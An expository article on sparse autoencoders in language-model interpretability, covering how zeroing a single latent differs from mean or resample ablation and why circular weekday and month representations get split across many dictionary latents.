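# Circular and multidimensional features split across sparse latents, and what zeroing one latent does to them

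## Sparse dictionaries, ablation and the case for zero as the default

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between input and output. For language models, one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that represents the model's internal activations as a combination of a few components, called latents. Researchers often test what a latent does by setting it to zero, letting the model run on, and looking at how the output changes. This makes sense if each latent stands for one concept. But language models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, around a circle, and a sparse autoencoder usually divides the circle among many latents. It is then much less clear what zeroing one of them does, or whether zero still means "absent".

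### From activations to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation, which we write as $x$. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in experiments, $x$ has 768 entries.

The layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and MLPs transform each token's vector separately. Both take the stream as input and add their results back into it, so anything an early layer adds or an experimenter changes can reach every later layer.

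Individual entries of an activation vector are rarely interpretable. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of various units of a small language model from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, while random latents from a sparse dictionary averaged 52.8.

Sparse dictionary methods depend on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If there is a direction for French text, for example, the activation of a token in a French sentence has a large component along it, and the activation of a token in an English sentence has none. A single number, the strength, gives the size of that component. Only a few of the many concepts a model can represent apply to any one token, so under this assumption each activation should be a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength.

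A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions from data. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give a form that covers the common designs. With slightly different letters, it is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and passes the resulting numbers (the pre-activations) through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. This gives one coefficient $z_i$ for each latent, the usual word for a dictionary entry. The decoder, on the right, scales each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by its coefficient, then adds the scaled directions and a constant vector $b$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Latents far outnumber the entries of the activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on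 Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, grows as the dictionary uses more latents or larger coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents are on:

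- ReLU with an L1 penalty turns on every latent whose pre-activation is above zero, and the penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients, pushes weak ones down to zero during training.
- TopK turns on the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU turns on a latent when its pre-activation clears a threshold that training sets separately for each latent, and its penalty counts how many latents are on.

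Two details matter later. The decoder directions have length one, by convention or by constraint. Without some such rule, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, an L1-trained dictionary could dodge its penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. With it, $z_i$ is simply the length of what latent $i$ contributes. And the reconstruction is never perfect. Marks and colleagues write the leftover as an explicit error term, $\varepsilon$:

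$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon .$$

In their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in activations.

### Taking one latent out

Now set $z_i$ to zero and leave everything else on the right-hand side alone, the error included. One term of the sum disappears, and the activation becomes

$$x' = x - z_i d_i .$$

The edit leaves every other coefficient unchanged, because the experimenter does not run the encoder again on the result. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies the same formula at every token position where the latent is on.

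The alternative is to feed the model the dictionary's reconstruction with latent $i$ missing. The activation then becomes $\hat{x} - z_i d_i$, which is $x - \varepsilon - z_i d_i$. This removes the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ as well as the latent's contribution, and removing the error can have a large effect. When Marks and colleagues substituted full reconstructions into Pythia-70M's residual stream, with no latent removed, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. A rise of 0.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 40%. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one latent.

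Keeping the dictionary's error when zeroing a latent makes for a clean comparison, but it does not guarantee complete removal. Let $x = (5, 3, 0.2)$ and $b = 0$, and suppose the dictionary describes $x$ with a coefficient of 4 on the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and 3 on $(0, 1, 0)$. The error is $(1, 0, 0.2)$. Zeroing the first latent gives $(1, 3, 0.2)$ if the error is kept and $(0, 3, 0)$ if only the reconstruction is used. The first result still has 1 unit along the direction meant to be removed, because the latent's coefficient was 4 while the activation had 5 units in that direction. This also happens in real dictionaries. An L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficients as well as their number, so it shrinks them and leaves part of what a latent should represent in the error.

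A longer edit also doesn't necessarily change the output more. Guo and colleagues ranked latents by how closely each one's activity tracked the answer across prompts. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

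### Rather than what?

Zero is only one value that an experimenter could put in place of $z_i$. For any replacement value $r$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (r - z_i)\,d_i ,$$

and the standard kinds of ablation differ in the choice of $r$. Zero ablation uses $r = 0$. Mean ablation uses the latent's average coefficient over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the coefficient that the latent has on another input; Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general technique as overwriting activations with ones saved from a different run. There are more exotic choices, such as the constant that leaves the model's loss as low as possible, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call optimal ablation.

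The measured effect is the output with $r$ minus the output with $z_i$. A latent's effect is therefore always defined relative to a replacement value, and anyone who reports an effect has chosen one, whether they thought about it or not.

The choice between mean and zero ablation can change which latents look important. Caples, an interpretability researcher, gives an example from a task on Python code. Latents that signal "this is Python" have much the same value on every example in the task. Mean ablation leaves them at roughly that value, so it has almost no effect and they are left out of the circuit, the set of parts that explains the behaviour. Zero ablation removes the information that the text is Python, so the circuit has to include them. Both results are right, because mean ablation finds what explains the variation between Python examples, while zero ablation finds what the model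 needs to handle them at all.

The choice of baseline can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues scored their GPT-4 dictionary by substituting its reconstructions into the model. Setting the residual stream entirely to zero ruins the predictions, and against that baseline the reconstructions recover 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues consider training compute a more natural measure, and the loss with the reconstructions is what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

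*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) generalizes this point by placing zero, mean and resample ablation of a model's components on a single scale of doses. In all three, the dose depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice, and it differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

Zero has a rather poor reputation as an ablation value for whole attention heads and MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model", though its main experiments use it. A head's output may stay near some value far from zero on every input, and later layers have adapted to that. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that because all components share the residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they normally get. In its experiments, the researchers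 had to keep more components to maintain performance when they used zero ablation.

### The case for zero

A sparse latent is a different sort of thing from an attention head, and the case for zero starts there.

Zero is by far the most common value for the average latent. In the residual-stream dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, an average of 54 to 108 of the 32,768 latents are active on each token, depending on the layer. Even excluding the many latents that never fired in the test batch, the average latent is off on about 99% of tokens.

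The choice of replacement value matters much less when a latent is rarely active. Suppose a latent is on for 1% of tokens, with an average coefficient of 5 when it is on. Its mean over ordinary text is only 0.05, and its value on a randomly drawn token is exactly zero 99% of the time. Mean, resample and zero ablation are therefore nearly equivalent, provided the comparison inputs are ordinary text. They differ when the comparison set is narrow, as with Caples's Python examples.

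Zero is a sparse latent's most common value, and it also seems the safest one to use for ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), a study of image classifiers, stated that fixing a unit at a value that is highly unlikely for it will probably hurt performance for that reason alone. In the networks it tested, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. Whatever explains that result, the principle clearly supports using zero for a latent that is nearly always at zero. On almost every token, latent $i$ already contributes nothing to the activation that later layers receive.

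If each concept is a direction with a strength, a strength of zero seems to mean that the concept is absent. The designers of SAEs built this reading in. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate JumpReLU with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU would let some of those low values through as false positives, so JumpReLU uses a threshold to set them to exactly zero. An attention head has no such mechanism, and nobody trained it to make an output of zero mean anything.

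Zero ablation is also convenient because it needs no comparison prompt, and for many behaviours a good one is hard to construct. It is easy to pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", but much harder to choose a counterpart for a paragraph of legal prose. The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair exists, but warns that it takes the model outside its normal range by construction. Zero ablation also leaves nothing to adjust, whereas steering adds some multiple of a decoder direction, and the researcher must decide how much to add. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares dictionaries trained on an image encoder from different random starts, uses ablation because it "has no strength to tune".

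Perhaps for these reasons, zero is common in current work on single latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses zero ablation across eight combinations of model and dictionary to test whether latents tied to one particular token are necessary. A method can also use zero as its baseline implicitly. An attribution graph maps which latents drive which others on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores each connection in such a graph by multiplying the source latent's coefficient by the target's local sensitivity to it. In the linearised model, this product is exactly how far the target's pre-activation would fall if the source were set to zero. Reading the score as "how much this latent matters" therefore assumes that zero is the default, meaning the value that represents the normal or absent condition.

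The case for zero as the default does not cover every latent. Some fire on a large share of tokens, so they may not be off on most of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that these latents often reflect meaningful representations and are not just artifacts of training. But extreme cases are rare. In a JumpReLU or TopK dictionary of 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or under 80 latents, fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

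### When a circuit method uses zero

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, uses three different ablation baselines. Their method treats latents and error terms as nodes in the model's computation and estimates how much each one affects some measure of the output. For grammatical agreement, they use pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and replace a latent's value on one prompt with its value on the other. To check whether a finished circuit accounts for the behaviour, they set each node outside it to that node's mean at each token position.

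Marks and colleagues use zero as the replacement value in two experiments where they have only a single input, and so no other prompt to take a value from. The first is a fully automatic search that groups thousands of text snippets by the model's internal state and looks for the circuit behind each group. The second uses a classifier they trained to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. A search based on zero ablation found 67 latents. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to gendered words, and ablated them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

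For comparison, they also removed the 55 units most responsible for the gender signal, once among latents and once among neurons. They set the latents to zero and the neurons to their means, which fits the case for zero, but they say they used zero in the search because they had no second input. The experiment shows that a search based on zero can find latents worth removing in bulk. They did not compare zero with another value or examine what zero means for a single latent.

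The case for zero is most open to doubt when several latents share one concept, because reading zero as "concept absent" assumes that the concept has one latent to itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAE latents tile the days of the week: each responds to a limited region of the shape that the days form. A latent that covers only the weekend would be off on most tokens, so zero would still be its most common value. But it would be zero on "Tuesday", where the concept of a day of the week is present, as well as on "banana", where it is absent.

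## How weekdays and months are arranged in a model's activations

A direction with a strength suits a concept that a token either has or lacks, such as being French text, but a weekday token is also one particular day out of seven. In several language models, the seven days lie around a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. If each day had its own direction instead, seven latents would be enough to represent them. The ring takes up at least two dimensions, but that alone doesn't make it a two-dimensional feature, since any two unrelated quantities can be plotted in two dimensions.

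### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a definition that tells the two cases apart. A feature, for them, is a function that assigns a vector $f$ to every input in some set, and the feature is active on that set. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

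- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The feature is then separable.
- The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. The feature is then a mixture.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

A Gaussian cloud is separable because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues also give the example of latitude and longitude, which occur together but are two separate facts about a place. Their example of a mixture is a one-hot code for dog breeds, which has one coordinate per breed, equal to 1 for the dog's breed and 0 for the rest. Each coordinate is zero for nearly every dog, so the code is a set of separate present-or-absent features. A circle is not separable, because under any rotation, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible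 values for the vertical one, so the two are far from independent. It is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no line contains a sizeable share of the inputs.

Real activations are noisy and never fit such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

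The separability index $S$ measures the mutual information between two parts of a feature, which is the number of bits that one part provides about the other and is zero when they are independent. In two dimensions, $S$ is the lowest value found across 1,000 rotations. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points that a straight stripe can contain. The stripe's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the typical distance of the points from its centre line, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

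Ideal shapes provide reference values for both indices. A round Gaussian cloud has $S = 0$ and a mixture index of about 8%, so it fails only the separability test. A one-hot code for seven equally common values has a mixture index of 6/7, or 86%, because each coordinate is zero for six of the seven values. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best stripe runs just inside the edge and contains about 22% of them. The corners of a regular heptagon give 29%, because a stripe can cover two corners but not three. Their separability index is 1.95 bits.

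Engels and colleagues found that the weekday representations bunch at the corners of a heptagon. Taken literally, their definition would count seven exact points as a mixture, because a line through two corners leaves $b = 0$ for two of the days. The claim that weekdays form an irreducible feature is therefore a matter of degree, meaning that they look much more like a circle than like a one-hot code. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed measures give a "degree" of reducibility that may be subjective.

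### Searching a dictionary for circles

They did not go looking for weekdays in particular. Their method starts from a trained SAE and assumes that if several latents share one irreducible feature, their decoder directions lie close together. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. There are three steps:

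1. Group the latents into clusters with similar decoder directions.
2. Rebuild each activation from one cluster alone, setting every other latent to zero and skipping tokens on which the whole cluster is off.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, in order. Then inspect the plots by eye or compute the two indices.

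As a check, they trained an SAE with 64 latents on artificial data made from two circles in perpendicular planes. The method recovered both circles almost exactly.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by hand. They picked out three by eye, in which the days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a ring. They then scored the clusters by multiplying $S$ by $1 - M_\epsilon$, using averages over several pairs of neighbouring principal components. The day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Another reasonable way of combining the two indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the result for months depends a good deal on the scoring. Because they chose the three clusters before ranking them, the ranks show that the indices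 are consistent with human judgement, but not that the indices alone would have singled these clusters out.

The dictionary for Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, is larger, with 65,536 latents at layer 8. The researchers linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and again found days and months arranged in rings. "Weekend" sat between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

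The method may well be part of the reason. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which reported the tiling of weekdays, argues that grouping latents by similar decoder directions is not always enough to find a feature manifold, the curved set of points that activations occupy as one concept varies. It instead groups latents by how often they fire together or exclude one another.

The rings also appear in activations analysed without an SAE, so they are not an artefact of the dictionaries. The same paper applied principal component analysis directly to activations from layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found the weekdays in a cycle. Engels and colleagues saw rings in the raw activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and could change the models' answers by moving the representation around the ring.

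### A cone, not a flat ring

Published plots of the weekday circle usually show the second and third principal components. Engels and colleagues call the first component an "intensity" direction. The ring's radius grows along this direction, so they suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

If a weekday can be more or less strongly present, the weekdays should form a cone. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write each feature's contribution to an activation as $\rho\,v$, where $v$ is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value and $\rho \ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is present. Each day then has its own ray starting at zero. The seven rays form a cone around a common axis, and the ring is a slice through that cone.

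A simple model captures this. For a weekday $k$, counted from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the weekday part of the activation at full intensity is

$$w + u_k, \qquad u_k = r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,e_1 + \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,e_2\right).$$

The vector $w$ is the same for all seven days and points along the cone's axis. The vector $u_k$ is a point on a circle of radius $r$, in the plane perpendicular to $w$ spanned by the unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$. For other intensities, the sum $w + u_k$ is multiplied by $\rho$, and the rest of the activation is added to the result.

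Suppose $w$ has length 2 and $r$ is 1. With the axis as the first coordinate, three of the days are

| Day | $w + u_k$ | Cosine similarity to Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Tuesday | (2, 0.62, 0.78) | 0.92 |
| Thursday | (2, −0.90, 0.43) | 0.62 |

Without $w$, the last two similarities would be 0.62 and −0.90. The shared part makes all weekdays look similar, even those on nearly opposite sides of the ring. Two points in the model could represent "nothing". The tip of the cone, $(0, 0, 0)$, represents no weekday, while the centre of the ring, $(2, 0, 0)$, represents a weekday but no particular one.

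The division into $w$ and $u_k$ is partly a convention. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, points out that when an activation is a sum of contributions from several concepts, a constant can be added to one contribution and subtracted from another without changing the activation. Modell resolves this by requiring the contribution under study to average to zero. In the weekday model, the seven $u_k$ sum to zero, so $w$ is the average of the seven days. An experimenter who estimates $w$ by averaging real activations will therefore also pick up anything else the seven prompts have in common.

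When Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley scaled Mistral 7B's day and month representations to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, the loops bent up and down along the third dimension. The usual two-dimensional plot hides this. Seven points can span up to six dimensions around their average, and for evenly spaced days these divide into three planes. The days go around once per week in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third. If all three circles have the same radius, every day is equally far from every other, as in a one-hot code. A bent loop lies somewhere between that code and a flat ring, which uses only the first plane.

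### In what sense this is still linear

Engels and colleagues reject only part of the idea that models represent concepts linearly, although their paper's title seems to reject all of it. They accept that the weekday feature lies in a small linear subspace but deny that this subspace is one-dimensional. Chris Olah draws the same distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and argues that one-dimensionality was never the important part. The important properties are that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one, and the cone has both.

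The flat ring doesn't provide a single number for the strength of "Tuesday". Projecting it onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. Modell and colleagues argue that when a manifold curves through more dimensions, a later layer can compute more functions of the concept with a simple projection. With all three weekday circles, a weighted sum of projections can give 1 for Tuesday and exactly 0 for every other day. Olah also warns against dismissing the later principal components as noise.

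### Where the circle comes from

Language models don't seem to learn the circle in order to do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has the weekday and month circles but can't do this arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it answered 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give, and 10 of 144 month questions. Llama 3.1 8B can do the sums, but according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), it works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14, with the mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February. By contrast, small networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, develop circles and use them to compute.

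The better-supported explanation is that the circle comes from patterns in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove this for word embeddings, which are simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The relevant quantity for words $i$ and $j$ is roughly

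$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two occur together and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. Training pushes the inner products of the word vectors towards these values.

Suppose that $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that it is the same for January and March as for June and August. Each row in the table of all twelve months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the year, and these waves give the coordinates of the word vectors. The constant wave gives every month the same value, like $w$. The wave that completes one cycle per year comes as a cosine and a sine, which together place the months on a circle, like $u_k$. Waves with more cycles per year add the bends to that circle.

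Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced words, the wave with $n$ cycles then has amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the range of the fall-off. The amplitude shrinks as $n$ grows, which explains why the plain circle dominates. But whatever the value of $\sigma$, $a_2$ is at least half of $a_1$, so the bends should be far from negligible. In three dimensions, the months do form a saddle, and Karkada and colleagues call the shape a "Pringle", after the crisps.

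The month embeddings still form a circle in the right order when the association between every pair of months in English Wikipedia is set to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. This test left out "May", whose use as a verb distorts its vector. Other words carry the information about order. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

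The proof doesn't cover full language models, though the predicted shapes match the month representations in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In that model, "May" is out of place on its own but moves towards its proper position when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The experiments cover months, years and US states, so applying the theory to weekdays assumes that their statistics have a similar symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. It recovers the month circle as a special case and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

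A second account adds limited space as a reason for the circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage and then to restore the list. When the network had only 1,000 numbers to store the list in, it arranged the months in a circle. It gave overlapping directions to words that often appear together, so "December" helped it restore "Christmas", whereas separate directions would take up more space. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more numbers, the directions for the months became perpendicular to one another and the circle disappeared.

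The two accounts agree on where the circle comes from but disagree on whether it persists as the vectors get larger. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, it persists at any vector size because word embeddings learn to match the associations between words. Prieto and colleagues' network learns to reproduce the words themselves, and if its vectors are large enough, it can do so perfectly while ignoring the associations. A language model predicts the next token, which differs somewhat from both tasks, so neither result settles whether larger models will keep their circles. Prieto and colleagues also note that circles can arise independently of the data's statistics, as in networks trained on modular addition, and that distinguishing the two kinds in real models remains an open problem.

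Modell and colleagues argue that if a concept's values correspond continuously to points in activation space, the representation must have the same topology as the concept, so a concept that loops back on itself is represented as a closed loop. They also prove that distances along the loop are proportional to distances in the concept if, in addition, cosine similarity falls off smoothly as values move apart. Their measurements on text embeddings of colours and calendar dates fit this reasonably well. Weekdays, however, are seven separate values, which only require seven separate points in any arrangement, so the theory predicts a ring only if the model represents the week as continuous time.

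## Why sparse dictionaries divide a circle among many latents

Trained dictionaries rarely use one latent for each coordinate of the weekday ring, even though two perpendicular directions can describe any point in a plane. Two such latents would be enough, perhaps with a third for the part that all seven days share. But a dictionary's coefficients can't be negative, and training limits either the number of active latents or the size of their coefficients. Both constraints favour latents that point at particular parts of the ring.

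### What it costs to describe a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and leave out the decoder's constant vector $b$ for now. A latent that points right can move the reconstruction to the right but never to the left. Two latents can therefore reach only the points in the wedge between them, so covering the whole circle takes at least three. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down are a natural choice, because each opposite pair acts as one coordinate that can be positive or negative.

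With $n$ evenly spaced latents, neighbours are an angle $\delta = 2\pi/n$ apart. Suppose a point lies between two neighbours, at an angle $\varphi$ from one of them. The coefficients that reproduce it exactly are

$$\frac{\sin(\delta-\varphi)}{\sin\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}.$$

Their sum is what an L1 penalty charges for that point. It equals 1 when the point lines up with a latent and is highest halfway between two. Averaged around the circle, it comes to

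$$\frac{2}{\delta}\tan\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

No set of latents can get below 1, because unit vectors whose coefficients add up to less than 1 can't produce a vector of length 1. More latents bring the average closer to that floor:

| Number of latents | Average L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one latent on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
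| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The last column matters for TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents rather than the sum of their coefficients. An exact reconstruction takes two latents at almost every point, however many the dictionary has. But adding latents to the dictionary makes it possible to approximate the circle more closely with only one active at a time. The average squared error with one active latent is $\tfrac12(1 - \sin\delta/\delta)$, which falls quickly as the latents get closer together.

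Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general lower bound on the number of latents in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature varies in all directions within $d$ dimensions, at most $k$ latents may be on at once, and no input may have an error above $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error means doubling the latents. Once $k$ reaches $d$, $d$ latents are enough, as long as coefficients can take either sign.

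Allowing negative coefficients would not remove the L1 incentive. Two perpendicular latents with signed coefficients have an L1 penalty proportional to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which also averages 1.273. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding another direction lowers the loss even in this case. The penalty shrinks every active coefficient by $\lambda/2$, so a point on the diagonal between two latents keeps an error along that diagonal. A new latent in that direction reduces the squared error at a rate of $1.41\lambda$ per unit of coefficient, while the penalty increases by only $\lambda$. Their proof covers only L1 penalties and assumes that every input has optimal coefficients.

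The shrinking also means that a trained dictionary won't produce the exact reconstruction in the table. For a point that lines up with one latent, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reconstructed circle has a radius of about 0.95. Adding latents beyond four lowers the best achievable loss only modestly, from about 0.122 toward a limit of 0.0975.

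Putting the constant vector $b$ back makes a two-latent solution possible. If $b$ moves the starting point to a corner below and to the left of the circle, every point on the circle lies above and to the right of it, so two latents can reach them all. Engels and colleagues trained an L1 dictionary with two latents on a single circle, and it learned this solution, with both latents on for every point. The solution has a high L1 penalty, at least 2 on average. When they allowed ten latents, $b$ went to roughly zero, the latents spread out around the circle, and only some were on at each point. The two-latent solution is even less suited to a language model's dictionary, which adds $b$ on every token, so other latents would have to cancel a shift that suited weekdays on unrelated tokens such as "banana".

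Unlike with a continuous circle, adding latents stops helping after seven if the days of the week are seven exact points. With one latent pointing at each day, only one latent is active at a time, the L1 penalty is exactly 1, and the reconstruction can be perfect. More latents would help only if the representation of a single day varies, for example between "Monday" in a calendar and "Monday" in a complaint about work.

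### When common manifolds take latents from rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. Each latent was active on its own arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, which levelled off only after the dictionary had dozens of latents.

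Their concern was what this does to the rest of the dictionary. If another latent on a common manifold lowers the loss more than a first latent for some rare concept, training will favour the manifold. They turn this into an allocation problem. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n)$ is the lowest loss that $n$ latents can achieve on it. With $N$ latents in total, the best dictionary solves

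$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is simply present or absent, a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further, so the $N$ most common features get one latent each. For a manifold, the loss can keep falling as more latents are added. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so bigger dictionaries cover fewer features per latent. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell very slowly, and all the others were simply present or absent. Only 3 million features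 had at least one latent in a dictionary of 100 million latents.

A plain circle can't cause this by itself, because the L1 penalty in the table exceeds 1 by only about $3.3/n^2$, and adding latents soon brings almost no further gain. But in experiments by Michaud and colleagues, some higher-dimensional spheres took at least 10,000 latents without levelling off, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Taken at face value, those numbers put real dictionaries in the bad regime. However, a latent's firing rate is a poor guide to a feature's frequency if several latents share one feature, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

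They also looked for crowding directly. Thousands of latents on one curve would have nearly identical decoder directions, so they measured the cosine similarity between each Gemma Scope latent and its nearest neighbour. Few latents had extremely similar neighbours. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in one that they examined, these neighbours were dead, meaning that they never fired in over 250 million tokens. This is decent evidence against massive crowding. It has little bearing on the weekday circle, because seven latents pointing at seven days would have a nearest-neighbour similarity of no more than 0.92 in the cone with $w$ of length 2 and $r$ of 1.

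### Rings that vary in size, and cones

Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiments with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from zero, so that the radius varied as well as the angle. Both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries stopped using extra latents at about $2d$, one for each direction along each of the $d$ axes, or four for a circle. They consider this result the strongest argument against crowding. Since weekday representations also vary in intensity, it seems to predict that a dictionary will use only a few broad latents for the weekdays.

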